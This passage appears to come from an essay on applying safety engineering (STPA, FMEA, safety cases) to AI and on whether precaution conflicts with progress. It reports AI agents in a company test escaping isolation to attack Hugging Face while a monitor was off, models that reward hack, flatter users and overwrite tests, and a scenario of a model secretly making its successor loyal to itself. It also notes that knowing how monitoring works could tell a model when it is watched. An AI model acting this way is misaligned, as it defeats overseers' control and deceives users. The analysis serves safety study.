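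The following year they applied both methods to systems that generate images from text. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. FMEA and STPA each revealed 22 possible problems in the stage where engineers prepare the training data. In one problem from the FMEA, a filter for removing foreign words might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, so the finished system would serve those groups badly. STPA revealed the same problem and some of a different kind. For example, the staff who decide what to filter might tell the engineers too late, which nobody could discover by testing the model.

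These were demonstrations based on interviews and published documents, and Rismani and colleagues didn't check whether the problems occur. In the 2024 study, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon used STPA on a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and, again, image generation. They found that the steps can be applied to AI but need adapting, especially for models whose workings and abilities are unclear.

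More recent work deals with frontier models. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own software. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), because FMEA starts from failures of single components. Among other things, they found that staff might shut down a misbehaving agent too late because the warning was stuck in a queue or the company's procedure for deciding took too long.

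They also reviewed what AI companies have published about their own controls. This material describes a way to widen an agent's use before a full audit, but no corresponding authority to narrow it. It mentions the power to pause or restrict an agent but doesn't identify who holds it. The companies may well have given someone that power, but outsiders can't tell.

Their third method, *functional resonance analysis* (FRAM), is used to find how normal work can weaken good controls. Over several months, a company might add exceptions to its permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the agent produces more and more code for the same number of reviewers. Each change is reasonable, but they all come from the same pressure to save time, so the controls weaken together. Even careful reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, so they tend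 to check that the code does what the agent says, which is easier than judging the code independently.

Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a company's records and couldn't confirm any of this. A few weeks later, OpenAI was late to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. This matches their analysis but isn't very impressive as a prediction, since a late response is easy to guess. But an analyst inside OpenAI could have traced the path a warning would take from the agents to the person able to stop them, and would probably have noticed that nobody had switched on the monitor for these tests.

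*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that none of the frontier AI companies describes a structured method of hazard analysis in any detail. The companies may do such analyses privately.

### A safety case for the calendar agent

A hazard analysis gives engineers a list of dangers, and a safety case has to convince someone else that they have dealt with them. It starts with a claim about a system in a particular use. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it. For the calendar agent, the case might run like this:

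- **Claim:** when staff at this firm use the agent to settle calendar clashes, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its emails will reveal private details to the wrong person.
- **Argument:** a separate program checks every email and blocks those containing anything labelled private, so a leak requires a way round the program, a fault in it, or a wrong label.
    - No email can get round the program. *Evidence:* the agent has no other route to the mail server, and hired attackers failed to find one.
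    - The program blocks what it should. *Evidence:* a mathematical check of its rules, and tests of the finished software.
    - The labels are correct. *Evidence:* staff checked a random sample of 30,000 events and found no private one marked as public.
    - All of this will stay true. *Evidence:* the firm won't change the model, the tools or the labelling without reviewing the case.

Anyone who doubts the conclusion can now identify exactly which part of the argument they disagree with. The labels are probably the weakest part. The sample is large enough by the rule of three, but the staff who check the labels may not know, for example, that Dr Shah treats cancer, so "Lunch with Dr Shah" could look harmless to them.

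The nuclear industry has long used safety cases. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, explain that a safety case classifies the parts of a plant by how much safety depends on them and analyses the design against the regulator's requirements. They expect the certainty required for nuclear uses to be a problem for safety cases about AI, but they don't go through a case line by line.

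A regulator would probably accept the limits on what the agent can reach, since an inspector can verify them without understanding the model. It would not accept the promise that everything will stay true if the firm rented its model from a company that replaces it every few months. And it would surely reject any step that relied on the model behaving well, for example because its developer had trained it to be discreet. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) explains why by discussing aircraft. Critical aircraft systems are allowed to fail at most once in a billion hours of use. Nobody can test for that long, so engineers also trace each safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it. This is hard to do for a large AI model, because it is difficult even to tell what the numbers inside it mean.

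A regulator would also be suspicious of small probabilities obtained by multiplying. Suppose the firm replaced its checking program with a second AI model. If the agent writes a leaking email once in 100 and the second model misses one leak in 100, multiplying gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is right only if the two make their mistakes independently. If both come from the same developer and share a blind spot, the second model may miss exactly the leaks the agent produces, and the rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, list this among the ways organisations underestimate risk. They say organisations multiply the probabilities that parts will fail, trust the manufacturer's low figures, and then ignore the result because it is so small.

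### Safety cases for frontier models and the loss of a Nimrod

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done more than any other public body to adapt safety cases to frontier models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that AISI was working on outline cases with two leading AI companies and several research groups. AISI's first published outline, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, is about cyberattacks. It is an *inability argument*, meaning that the case relies on tests showing that the model isn't good enough at attacking computers to do serious harm, even if its users want it to.

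Inability arguments are the easiest to make, but they are the first to stop working as models become more capable. OpenAI can't use one for GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks, because it has itself put the model at its Critical level. A company in that position has to argue instead that its safeguards would hold even if the model worked against them, or that the model can be trusted. So far, AISI and its partners have published only sketches of both kinds of argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), none of the work it cites on safety cases for alignment had been formally peer reviewed. In January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) noted that no frontier AI company had yet published a safety case.

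In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. The method is awkward to apply at that stage because a model in training has no customers and no stated use. The claim would have to be about the company's own computers, for instance that the agents in a training run can't communicate with each other or reach the internet. A written case making that claim would have been useful in 2026. OpenAI's agents disproved the claim in May, so if the person responsible for the case had been told, they would have had to withdraw it two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

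A safety case can also do harm by reassuring people. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking or overflowing fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence in the preceding years, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. A good safety case would have found the danger, since the pipe had been next to the fuel system for decades.

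The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the Nimrod disaster for the government in 2009 and called the work on the safety case a lamentable job from start to finish. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The ministry and the adviser both accepted the case. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the aircraft, and suggested renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

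AI companies would face the same temptation with less time. The team writing the safety case would work for the company that wants to release the model, and a rival might release one next week. A company can appoint a critic, and Kroll and his co-authors think a safety case is well suited to this because it sets out claims to attack. They also cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group knew the dissent was only an exercise. A critic needs independence, access to the evidence and influence over the decision. In the Nimrod case, the adviser's formal independence wasn't enough.

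### The charge that AI safety isn't safety engineering

The engineers' main objection is that safety is a property of a whole system in use, not of a single part. A bolt, for example, can't be called safe until someone says what it holds up. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI researchers mostly test, train and filter models, which may make one part of a system more reliable, and then call the result safety. The word, borrowed from engineering, suggests the care that goes into an aircraft, although nobody has analysed how people will use the model or what happens around it.

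One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added a new flight control system and told regulators that it had already worked well in a military tanker. The tanker's version differed in important ways, which Boeing didn't explain to the airliner's pilots. After two crashes, authorities grounded the fleet. Boeing's evidence was about a component in a different aircraft. On this view, an AI company that reports a model's score on a safety benchmark is offering the same kind of evidence.

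Another example is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much a patient would cost and used that as a measure of how ill the patient was. Less money goes to Black patients than to white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Its developers had worried about bias but missed this. Testing the accuracy of its cost predictions would not have revealed the problem, because even perfect predictions would have done the same harm.

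Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology and a co-author of Rismani's, goes further. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. Software that can do almost anything becomes so complex that nobody can say what it should and shouldn't do, so nobody can vouch for it. Engineers call this the *curse of flexibility*. Dobbe therefore argues that certifying such a model would be worse than useless, because official approval would help companies keep their products secret. The article compares this with the Peanut Corporation of America, whose contaminated peanuts killed nine people after its chief executive ordered staff to retest them until they passed.

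Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has worked on the safety of nuclear plants, proposed in 2023 that analysts assess an AI system for a defined set of operating conditions, as developers of self-driving cars do. She also objected to treating a model's alignment with human values as the same thing as safety. Deborah Raji and Dobbe argued that year that AI accidents have as much to do with organisations as with technology. Raji had earlier recommended FMEA for audits inside AI companies, which she and her co-authors described as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

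Much of this criticism is hard to dispute. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, concedes the main point, that evaluations tend to look exclusively at the model. The Hugging Face incident fits the criticism too. Even if the model had scored better on a test, the monitor would still have been off and managers still wouldn't have known what had crashed the software store.

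Kroll and his co-authors also reject the excuse that software companies can't work this way, since the large ones already do when their income depends on it. To keep websites running, they give each service an *error budget*. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes a month, and once it has used up those minutes, new features have to wait. This works because managers agree to the delay before anyone wants to launch something. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because an error budget allows some failure, while safety engineers try to avoid losses altogether.

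### General-purpose models and parts with goals

AI researchers can reply that a general-purpose model has no fixed use to analyse. Makers of medical devices have to state an intended use, and the required precautions depend on it. A tongue depressor needs far fewer than a brain implant. Raji and her co-authors point out that the same algorithm might recognise cats or tumours. A frontier model can do both and also write the calendar agent's emails. The people Rismani interviewed had the same doubt about using FMEA or STPA on large language models. Doshi and her co-authors stick to narrow agents because they don't think anyone can write precise safety requirements for a general one.

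Dobbe would see this reply as conceding his point, and might answer that nobody should call a product safe if nobody can say what it is for. Khlaaf's proposal is more practical, since a firm that installs a calendar agent can define its use and analyse that. But analysing each use doesn't cover a person who uses a general chatbot to plan an attack, because no firm would list that as an operating condition. Also, a fault in the model appears in every product built on it, and the firms selling those products can't repair it. Somebody therefore has to study the model itself. Kroll and his co-authors accept that good components are necessary, and object only when companies treat them as sufficient.

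The other reply is that the classical methods assume that a system's parts don't pursue goals. Steam in a boiler, for example, doesn't look for the weakest seam. Carlucci and colleagues admit that FRAM assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and that an agent trying to evade its monitor would violate that assumption.

STPA works better here because an analyst can list an agent's goals as a possible cause. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) does this for an agent that flags conversations. In one scenario, the agent seems to work normally but chooses what to flag based on its own aims. In another, it has acquired a separate goal of learning from the internet and from agents in other systems.

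Writing down the agent's goal is easier than blocking the routes by which the agent could pursue it, and an analyst can block only the routes she has thought of. A diagram of OpenAI's test in July would have shown each agent connected to its own task, with no line between any two agents. A careful analyst might have noticed that they all used the same software store, but she would have had to start again when the agents found another route. Security engineers are used to opponents who look for new routes. They limit what an intruder can reach, hire people to attack the system, and expect to repeat the exercise. An AI company needs their methods as well as Leveson's.

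The criticism is weakest where Kroll and colleagues refuse to consider disasters caused by AI itself, on the grounds that discussing them distracts from how real systems fail. One lesson they draw from past disasters is that organisations underestimate risk because they can't imagine what might go wrong. By that reasoning, an analyst shouldn't rule out a hazard before the analysis begins. Kroll and colleagues may still be right about where most harm comes from today.

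## Whether planning for failure serves people who expect success

An engineer who lists the ways a product could fail usually expects it to work. Some people who expect AI to go well say they look for its dangers in the same spirit. Their argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much a precaution, especially a slow one, is worth to an optimist. Thinking and writing about failure can also do harm, possibly to the models themselves.

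### Apollo and the good future

In his TED talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark (2018) answered people who had told him that warnings about AI were scaremongering. He said that before Apollo 11, NASA thought through everything that could go wrong when it put people on top of explosive fuel tanks and sent them where nobody could help. He called this the "safety engineering that insured the success of the mission" (Amara transcript).

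NASA also believed that planning for failure helps people who expect success. Rice, in *Apollo Experience Report Safety Activities*, credits the success of American crewed spaceflight largely to management's emphasis on safety. Schaefer, an engineer who joined the lunar module's crew systems group in 1966, recalls in *Lunar Landing Nightmares* that someone at the weekly staff meetings would occasionally point out a single failure that neither the backup systems nor the astronauts could deal with. NASA also tested in stages. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* describes how each mission had to meet set criteria before the next could go ahead, up to Apollo 10, which descended to within 15 kilometres of the Moon without landing.

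But NASA missed one of the worst dangers, a fire that killed three astronauts in their capsule during a launch-pad rehearsal in January 1967. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, says that nobody had anticipated the fire and that the programme gave much more attention to safety afterwards. So Apollo owed part of its success to learning from an accident. Apollo was also a single programme with a huge budget, so it can't show how much the planning contributed. It does show that people can spend years looking for ways their work could fail while fully intending to succeed.

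Dario Amodei makes a similar claim about AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He says that people take him for a pessimist because he talks so much about risks, but that he does so because the risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. He also gives a reason to work on risks even if they are small. He argues that market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits whatever he does, while people's choices can greatly change the risks, so his effort makes more difference there.

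Amodei's 2026 essays keep this position, but he has become more willing to slow AI development for safety. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, and he called a substantial slowdown of AI untenable. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he still expected that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he now wanted companies to slow down. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he still opposes a complete stop.

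Amodei makes his living selling AI, so he has an interest in believing that someone can build it safely. But readers can check his argument without trusting him, because most of it is arithmetic.

### What a precaution is worth to an optimist

Let V be the difference in value between success and failure, p the probability of failure, and r the share of that probability that a measure removes. The measure is then worth

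p × r × V

Suppose $1 billion is at stake and a measure halves the chance of failure. For someone who is 95% sure of success, the measure cuts that chance from 5% to 2.5%, so she should pay up to $25 million for it. Someone who is only 50% sure should pay up to $250 million, because the chance falls from 50% to 25%. The optimist will rightly turn down some precautions that the other person would buy, but a measure that works is worth something to her unless she is certain of success.

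A pessimist may even value a safety measure less than an optimist does. If he thinks failure is 90% likely and that the measure would remove only a hundredth of that risk, it is worth 0.9% of the stake to him. This fits Crawford's distinction, in his essay for The Roots of Progress, between complacent optimists, who dismiss risks, and defeatist pessimists, who want to slow or stop progress. He wants people who favour technology to look for risks eagerly, because they believe somebody can solve them.

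An optimist's 95% confidence in success may already assume that precautions will be taken. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei is optimistic only if AI leaders and governments are candid with people and take the threats more seriously than they do now. An optimist of this kind would be making a mistake if he skipped a precaution because he was 95% sure, since his estimate depends on taking it. If he would be only 90% sure without the precaution, it is worth 5% of the stake.

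### When the precaution delays the benefits

So far the measure has cost only money, but a delay would make people miss out on benefits that the optimist expects. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Call the value of failure zero, and suppose a delay halves the chance of failure but loses a share c of the value of success. The delay is worthwhile if

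(1 − p/2) × (1 − c) > 1 − p

which means that c must be less than (p/2) / (1 − p/2). For someone 95% sure of success, the limit is about 2.6%. For someone 50% sure, it is 33%.

How many years this allows depends on how much is lost each year. One can make an assumption that strongly favours haste: success would end all deaths at once, failure would kill everyone, and only people alive today count. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of those alive. Ignoring changes in the death rate, the longest delay worth accepting would be:

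| Chance of failure without the delay | Largest acceptable loss | Longest acceptable delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 8 months |
| 5% | 2.6% | 3.4 years |
| 50% | 33% | 44 years |

If AI would prevent only some deaths, or if future generations count too, each year of delay loses a smaller share of what is at stake, and longer delays become worthwhile. But an 80-year-old thinking only of himself has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, so even at a 5% risk of disaster he should wait no more than about six months. People who agree about the danger can therefore differ on whether to pause.

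Amodei says "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If that means halving it, a two-year delay would be worthwhile at a 5% risk but not at 1%. This also assumes people use the time well. In his September essay, Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A delay by careful companies may also not reduce the risk at all if careless ones overtake them, which is why he wants companies and governments to coordinate.

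### Imagining that a plan has failed

The value of a precaution that stops a known danger is fairly easy to estimate. Planning for failure also includes looking for dangers nobody has noticed, and the value of that search depends on whether people find any.

The best-known evidence comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on *prospective hindsight*, their term for looking back on a future event as if it had already happened. They asked people to explain outcomes, telling some that the outcome was certain and others that it was only possible. Those told it was certain gave about 30% more reasons, and their reasons were more often concrete events. The difference came from certainty, while moving the event from the future to the past had little effect by itself.

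The psychologist Gary Klein built a method called the *premortem* on this idea. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that it has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, and then the leader collects the reasons. In a 2007 article in Harvard Business Review, Klein wrote that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30%. The study doesn't support the word "correctly", because Mitchell and her colleagues counted and classified reasons but didn't measure whether they were right, so a longer list may contain more real dangers or just more guesses.

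In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university and had them assess it by different methods, including a premortem and a list of pros and cons. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, as planners often do, but it would be harmful if the plan deserved their confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the premortem improved the plan.

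The premortem's other advantage is probably social. Someone who doubts a project in an ordinary meeting may seem disloyal, much as someone who leaves a smoky room may seem foolish. In a premortem, the leader starts by asking everyone to imagine that the project has failed, so everyone is expected to explain why.

Research on individuals gives less support to the claim that thinking about failure helps optimists. In 1986 Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described *defensive pessimists*, people who usually do well but expect to do badly and prepare by going over what could go wrong. They did worse when experimenters assured them that they would do well. In a later darts experiment, Norem and Stacie Spencer had people imagine either making mistakes and correcting them, throwing perfectly, or relaxing. Defensive pessimists threw best after imagining mistakes and correcting them, while optimists threw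 best after imagining relaxing.

So an optimist may well perform worse if he dwells on failure just before he acts. But these studies are about nerves, and a company designing an AI model has months to think and many people to do it. It can assign the worrying to people who are good at it, as the lunar module's builders did with Schaefer.

### Where foresight runs out

*Draft for comment*, an early version of an essay by Crawford, says that anticipating risks means identifying them from theory before anyone has experienced them. Beyond a certain point this is impossible, and trying to do it becomes "prophecy", a term he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. For example, nobody guessed at first that X-rays could be dangerous, because people can't see or feel them.

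Crawford still wants people to try within those limits. He adds that general abilities help with dangers nobody has predicted. For example, a drug that worked against many viruses would help in a pandemic caused by a new one. In a comment under the draft, Crawford says that people can't learn from a mistake that ends humanity, so the worst risks need the most analysis in advance. This is a good reason to want foresight, but it doesn't make foresight easier, so Wildavsky's learning from error and Crawford's theory could both fail on the same danger.

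Unlike prophecy, planning leads to something a person can check or change. A single failure in the lunar module's design meets this standard. The claim that "AI will turn against us" meets it only once someone says which behaviour would be an early sign and how to test for it. Amodei objects on similar grounds to people who think that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He says they mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof, and that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat stories about it turn out wrong. He accepts a more modest claim, that models already develop many strange behaviours and that some of these could become dangerous as models grow more capable. Neat stories in which AI is bound to stay harmless deserve the same suspicion, and Amodei rejects them too.

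Detailed stories can also distort people's priorities. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America in the coming year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first question already included floods caused by a California earthquake. A story about an AI that escapes and builds a virus may seem more likely than the broader event "an AI system causes mass deaths", and may attract money that would do more good elsewhere.

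Planners can partly correct for this by comparing many scenarios and by estimating how likely the broad category is before they look at specific cases. Safety engineers use formal methods that make them examine a whole system instead of starting with the most frightening scenario. Planners also don't need to believe a scenario to learn from it. Practising for one kind of cyberattack may reveal that nobody knows who can shut down the servers, which would matter in other emergencies too.

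### Warnings that frighten or tempt people

NASA's Apollo programme dropped mathematical risk analysis because the results were unacceptably pessimistic, according to Jones (2018) in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*. One analysis had put the chance of success below 5%. Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, says that people at NASA believed the predictions of many deaths but thought the predictions could damage the programme.

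The predictions were badly wrong about Apollo, which landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts and brought every crew home from space. NASA also kept doing other safety work, and Rice's report includes a risk assessment for Apollo 16. But NASA then designed the Space Shuttle without mathematical risk analysis, assuming that good engineering would make it very safe. Two of the five shuttles that flew in space were lost with their crews. Jones traces the losses to the Apollo-era administrator's wish to avoid a bad public reaction. This seems to put too much blame on one decision, since engineers warned about the cold the night before Challenger was destroyed in 1986 and managers launched anyway. Jones argues more convincingly that analysis would have exposed the risks in the Shuttle's design while NASA could still change it.

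People who hear a warning may give up instead of acting on it. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024), a commentary from a legal technology organisation, says that "cynical focus on everything that can go wrong" never produces progress. Yet it also recommends working to reduce the risks, so it objects mostly to tone. Amodei partly agrees. He says people need hope as well as fear, and he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

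In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur and caricatures people who are more worried than he is. It would be unfair to treat every high estimate of risk as fatalism. People are discouraged by the belief that nothing they do will help, which in the formula means that r is zero. Someone can think disaster is likely and still work hard to prevent it. A warning that includes something people can do should therefore discourage fewer of them, although nobody seems to have measured this for AI.

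The opposite danger is that a warning attracts people to the technology. Saying that AI could become powerful enough to take over the world implies that it would be extremely valuable to whoever controlled it. Amodei calls AI a "glittering prize" that makes restraint very difficult. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding, and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was not a neutral judge, but he was in a position to know why he helped start OpenAI.

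Yudkowsky's warnings may therefore have hastened what he feared. This is a serious objection to publicising a danger that few people know about, but it is much weaker now that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. It has never been a strong objection to planning inside a company, because an engineer who looks for the flaw in an agent's permissions isn't telling investors about the value of AGI.

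### Models that learn from stories about bad models

Writing about how AI might fail could make those failures more likely, a risk Apollo's engineers didn't face because a rocket doesn't learn from its hazard analysis. Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about AI that rebels and research papers about AI that deceives its makers. If a model learns from this text that AI systems misbehave, it may do the same when someone asks it to act as an AI assistant. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives an example of the mechanism, in which a model learned only from descriptions of a hypothetical assistant and could then act as that assistant.

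In early 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested this on *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. They trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but didn't demonstrate how to do it. The models then behaved somewhat worse. For example, they flattered users more and occasionally overwrote the tests meant to check their code. Documents saying that Claude never reward hacked either had no effect or improved behaviour. Further ordinary training removed the most serious behaviour.

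Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in other ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises their finding that standard training made such a model behave safely in chats but not when it acted as an agent. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when documents broke the link between reward hacking and being bad. What a model has read about an action's meaning may therefore matter as much as the action itself.

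Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the most direct test so far in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The other two got the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems facing important decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

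They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The researchers had written documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over. The models chose the bad action this often:

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
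|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's lower rates suggest that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse. But the filter removed about 9% of the documents, including general discussion of AI and fiction about evil robots, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from writing about AI safety. Adding more stories of bad behaviour had little effect, and none in the held-back scenarios.

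Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it lasted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with extra good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained with extra bad examples ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. When they added the bad examples late in training instead, the harm persisted.

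These models are far smaller than frontier models, and choosing between two written options isn't the same as acting. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The good examples also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points and didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

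Still, the results are not a reason to avoid writing about how AI could fail. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so their writers had to think of the harmful action first. The filtered model, which was trained on very little text about such situations, did much worse than the model trained on text that showed them handled well. Developers can also add good examples late. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of the initial training, the final model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout.

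Developers should probably keep some planning documents out of training data. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. But a model that knows nothing about these methods would be less useful for improving them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests training a separate version of the model for alignment research and putting it under stricter safeguards.

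## Whether safety work is opposed to technological progress

Training a model on stories about AI behaving well is cheap, and in experiments by Tice and colleagues it lowered scores on general ability only slightly. A company might do it just to get a better product. Other precautions take months or stop a project. Crawford's claim that safety work is part of technological progress applies to all of these precautions, but it is much easier to believe about some than others.

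### Crawford's argument

Crawford's essay for The Roots of Progress starts with the dangers people faced before modern technology. Disease, famine, fire and storms killed people at every age, often without warning. Technology has since made life much safer, although it also brought boiler explosions, car crashes and toxic chemicals. Crawford concludes that safety is an achievement, like wealth, and that people who are proud of progress should want more safety.

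Crawford then describes how safety work shifted from reacting to harm to anticipating it. The first cars had no turn signals, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation. Engineers fixed such problems, but only after people had been hurt or killed. During the twentieth century the public increasingly demanded tests before a product went on sale, and Crawford sees early work on the risks of AI as part of the same trend. He thinks the trend is rational, because people who no longer fear cholera or a mine collapse are less willing to accept a new danger. The trend is clearest for products with a history of hurting people, such as drugs. Social media had no such history, and companies launched it with very little testing of its effects on users.

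Crawford wants technologists to take charge of this work, partly because they are the first to see a new danger. His example in *Draft for comment* is Kevin Esvelt, who had the idea for a CRISPR-based gene drive, a way of spreading a gene through a wild population. Esvelt thought through how somebody might misuse it before he told even the senior geneticist he worked with. Crawford also argues that the public is already worried about AI, so if technologists offer no plan that lets development continue, governments will adopt somebody else's.

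In the draft, Crawford called safety "a part of progress, not something opposed to it". One reader replied that safety has diminishing returns like everything else, and that people can use it to attack progress. Crawford changed "part" to "dimension" in the published version and added a discussion of trade-offs. If safety is one dimension of progress alongside speed, cost and power, losses on the others can outweigh a gain in safety. New technology sometimes avoids the trade-off. Electric lamps, for example, were brighter than gas lamps and started fewer fires.

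Jason Crawford's 2023 essay on AI again describes safety as a part of progress. But he also blames concern for safety for harming nuclear power and medical treatment, stopping useful clinical trials, and making it harder to have children. He adds that safety campaigns attract companies that want to keep out competitors. He therefore accepts much of what his opponents say about the past.

### Andreessen and the invisible graveyard

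Marc Andreessen, the investor who compared resistance to AI with the red flag laws, thinks AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He therefore writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names for what he describes as a long campaign against technology.

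Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create. If that is true of AI, nearly all of the loss from delaying a useful product falls on the public rather than the company. This is a good argument, but Andreessen leaves out that a company also bears only part of the harm its product does to strangers.

A reply in Fortune (2023) contained two questions: was anyone seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what about the lives that AI might end? The second question is the better one. Even if nobody wants to slow down medical AI, scientists increasingly use the same frontier models as everyone else, so pausing the development of those models would delay some medical work too.

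Brian Williamson makes a more specific case in an opinion piece for CEPA, a policy institute. More than a million people die on the roads each year, and by his figures Waymo's driverless cars were 6.7 times less likely than human drivers to be in a crash that injured someone, a reduction of about 85%. If such cars did a tenth of the world's driving and cut deaths by as much as injuries, they would save about 85,000 lives a year. Results from a few American cities may not carry over elsewhere, though. Williamson argues that special rules for AI are unnecessary because a new drug has to pass clinical trials whether a chemist or a computer discovered it. This argument works for drugs and cars, but not for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they weren't part of any product that an existing safety regulator was checking.

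In Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that people who would have lived if a good drug had been approved sooner are buried in an "invisible graveyard". Regulators have a reason to delay too much, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and take legal action, while nobody blames the regulator when patients die of their disease waiting for a good one.

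But the people saved by a precaution are hard to identify too. No American knows that she would have been born without arms if Frances Kelsey had approved thalidomide in 1960. An AI company that prevents a disaster will have trouble proving that there would have been one, and its shareholders will see only the delay. Whether too much caution is more common than too little therefore depends on who decides and whom they answer to. A drug regulator gets blamed mainly for approving harmful drugs, while a company racing its competitors loses customers mainly by releasing too late.

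### What stricter drug approval cost

A 1962 US law made companies prove that their drugs were effective. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted the new chemical compounds sold as drugs in the United States before and after the law. The average fell from 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

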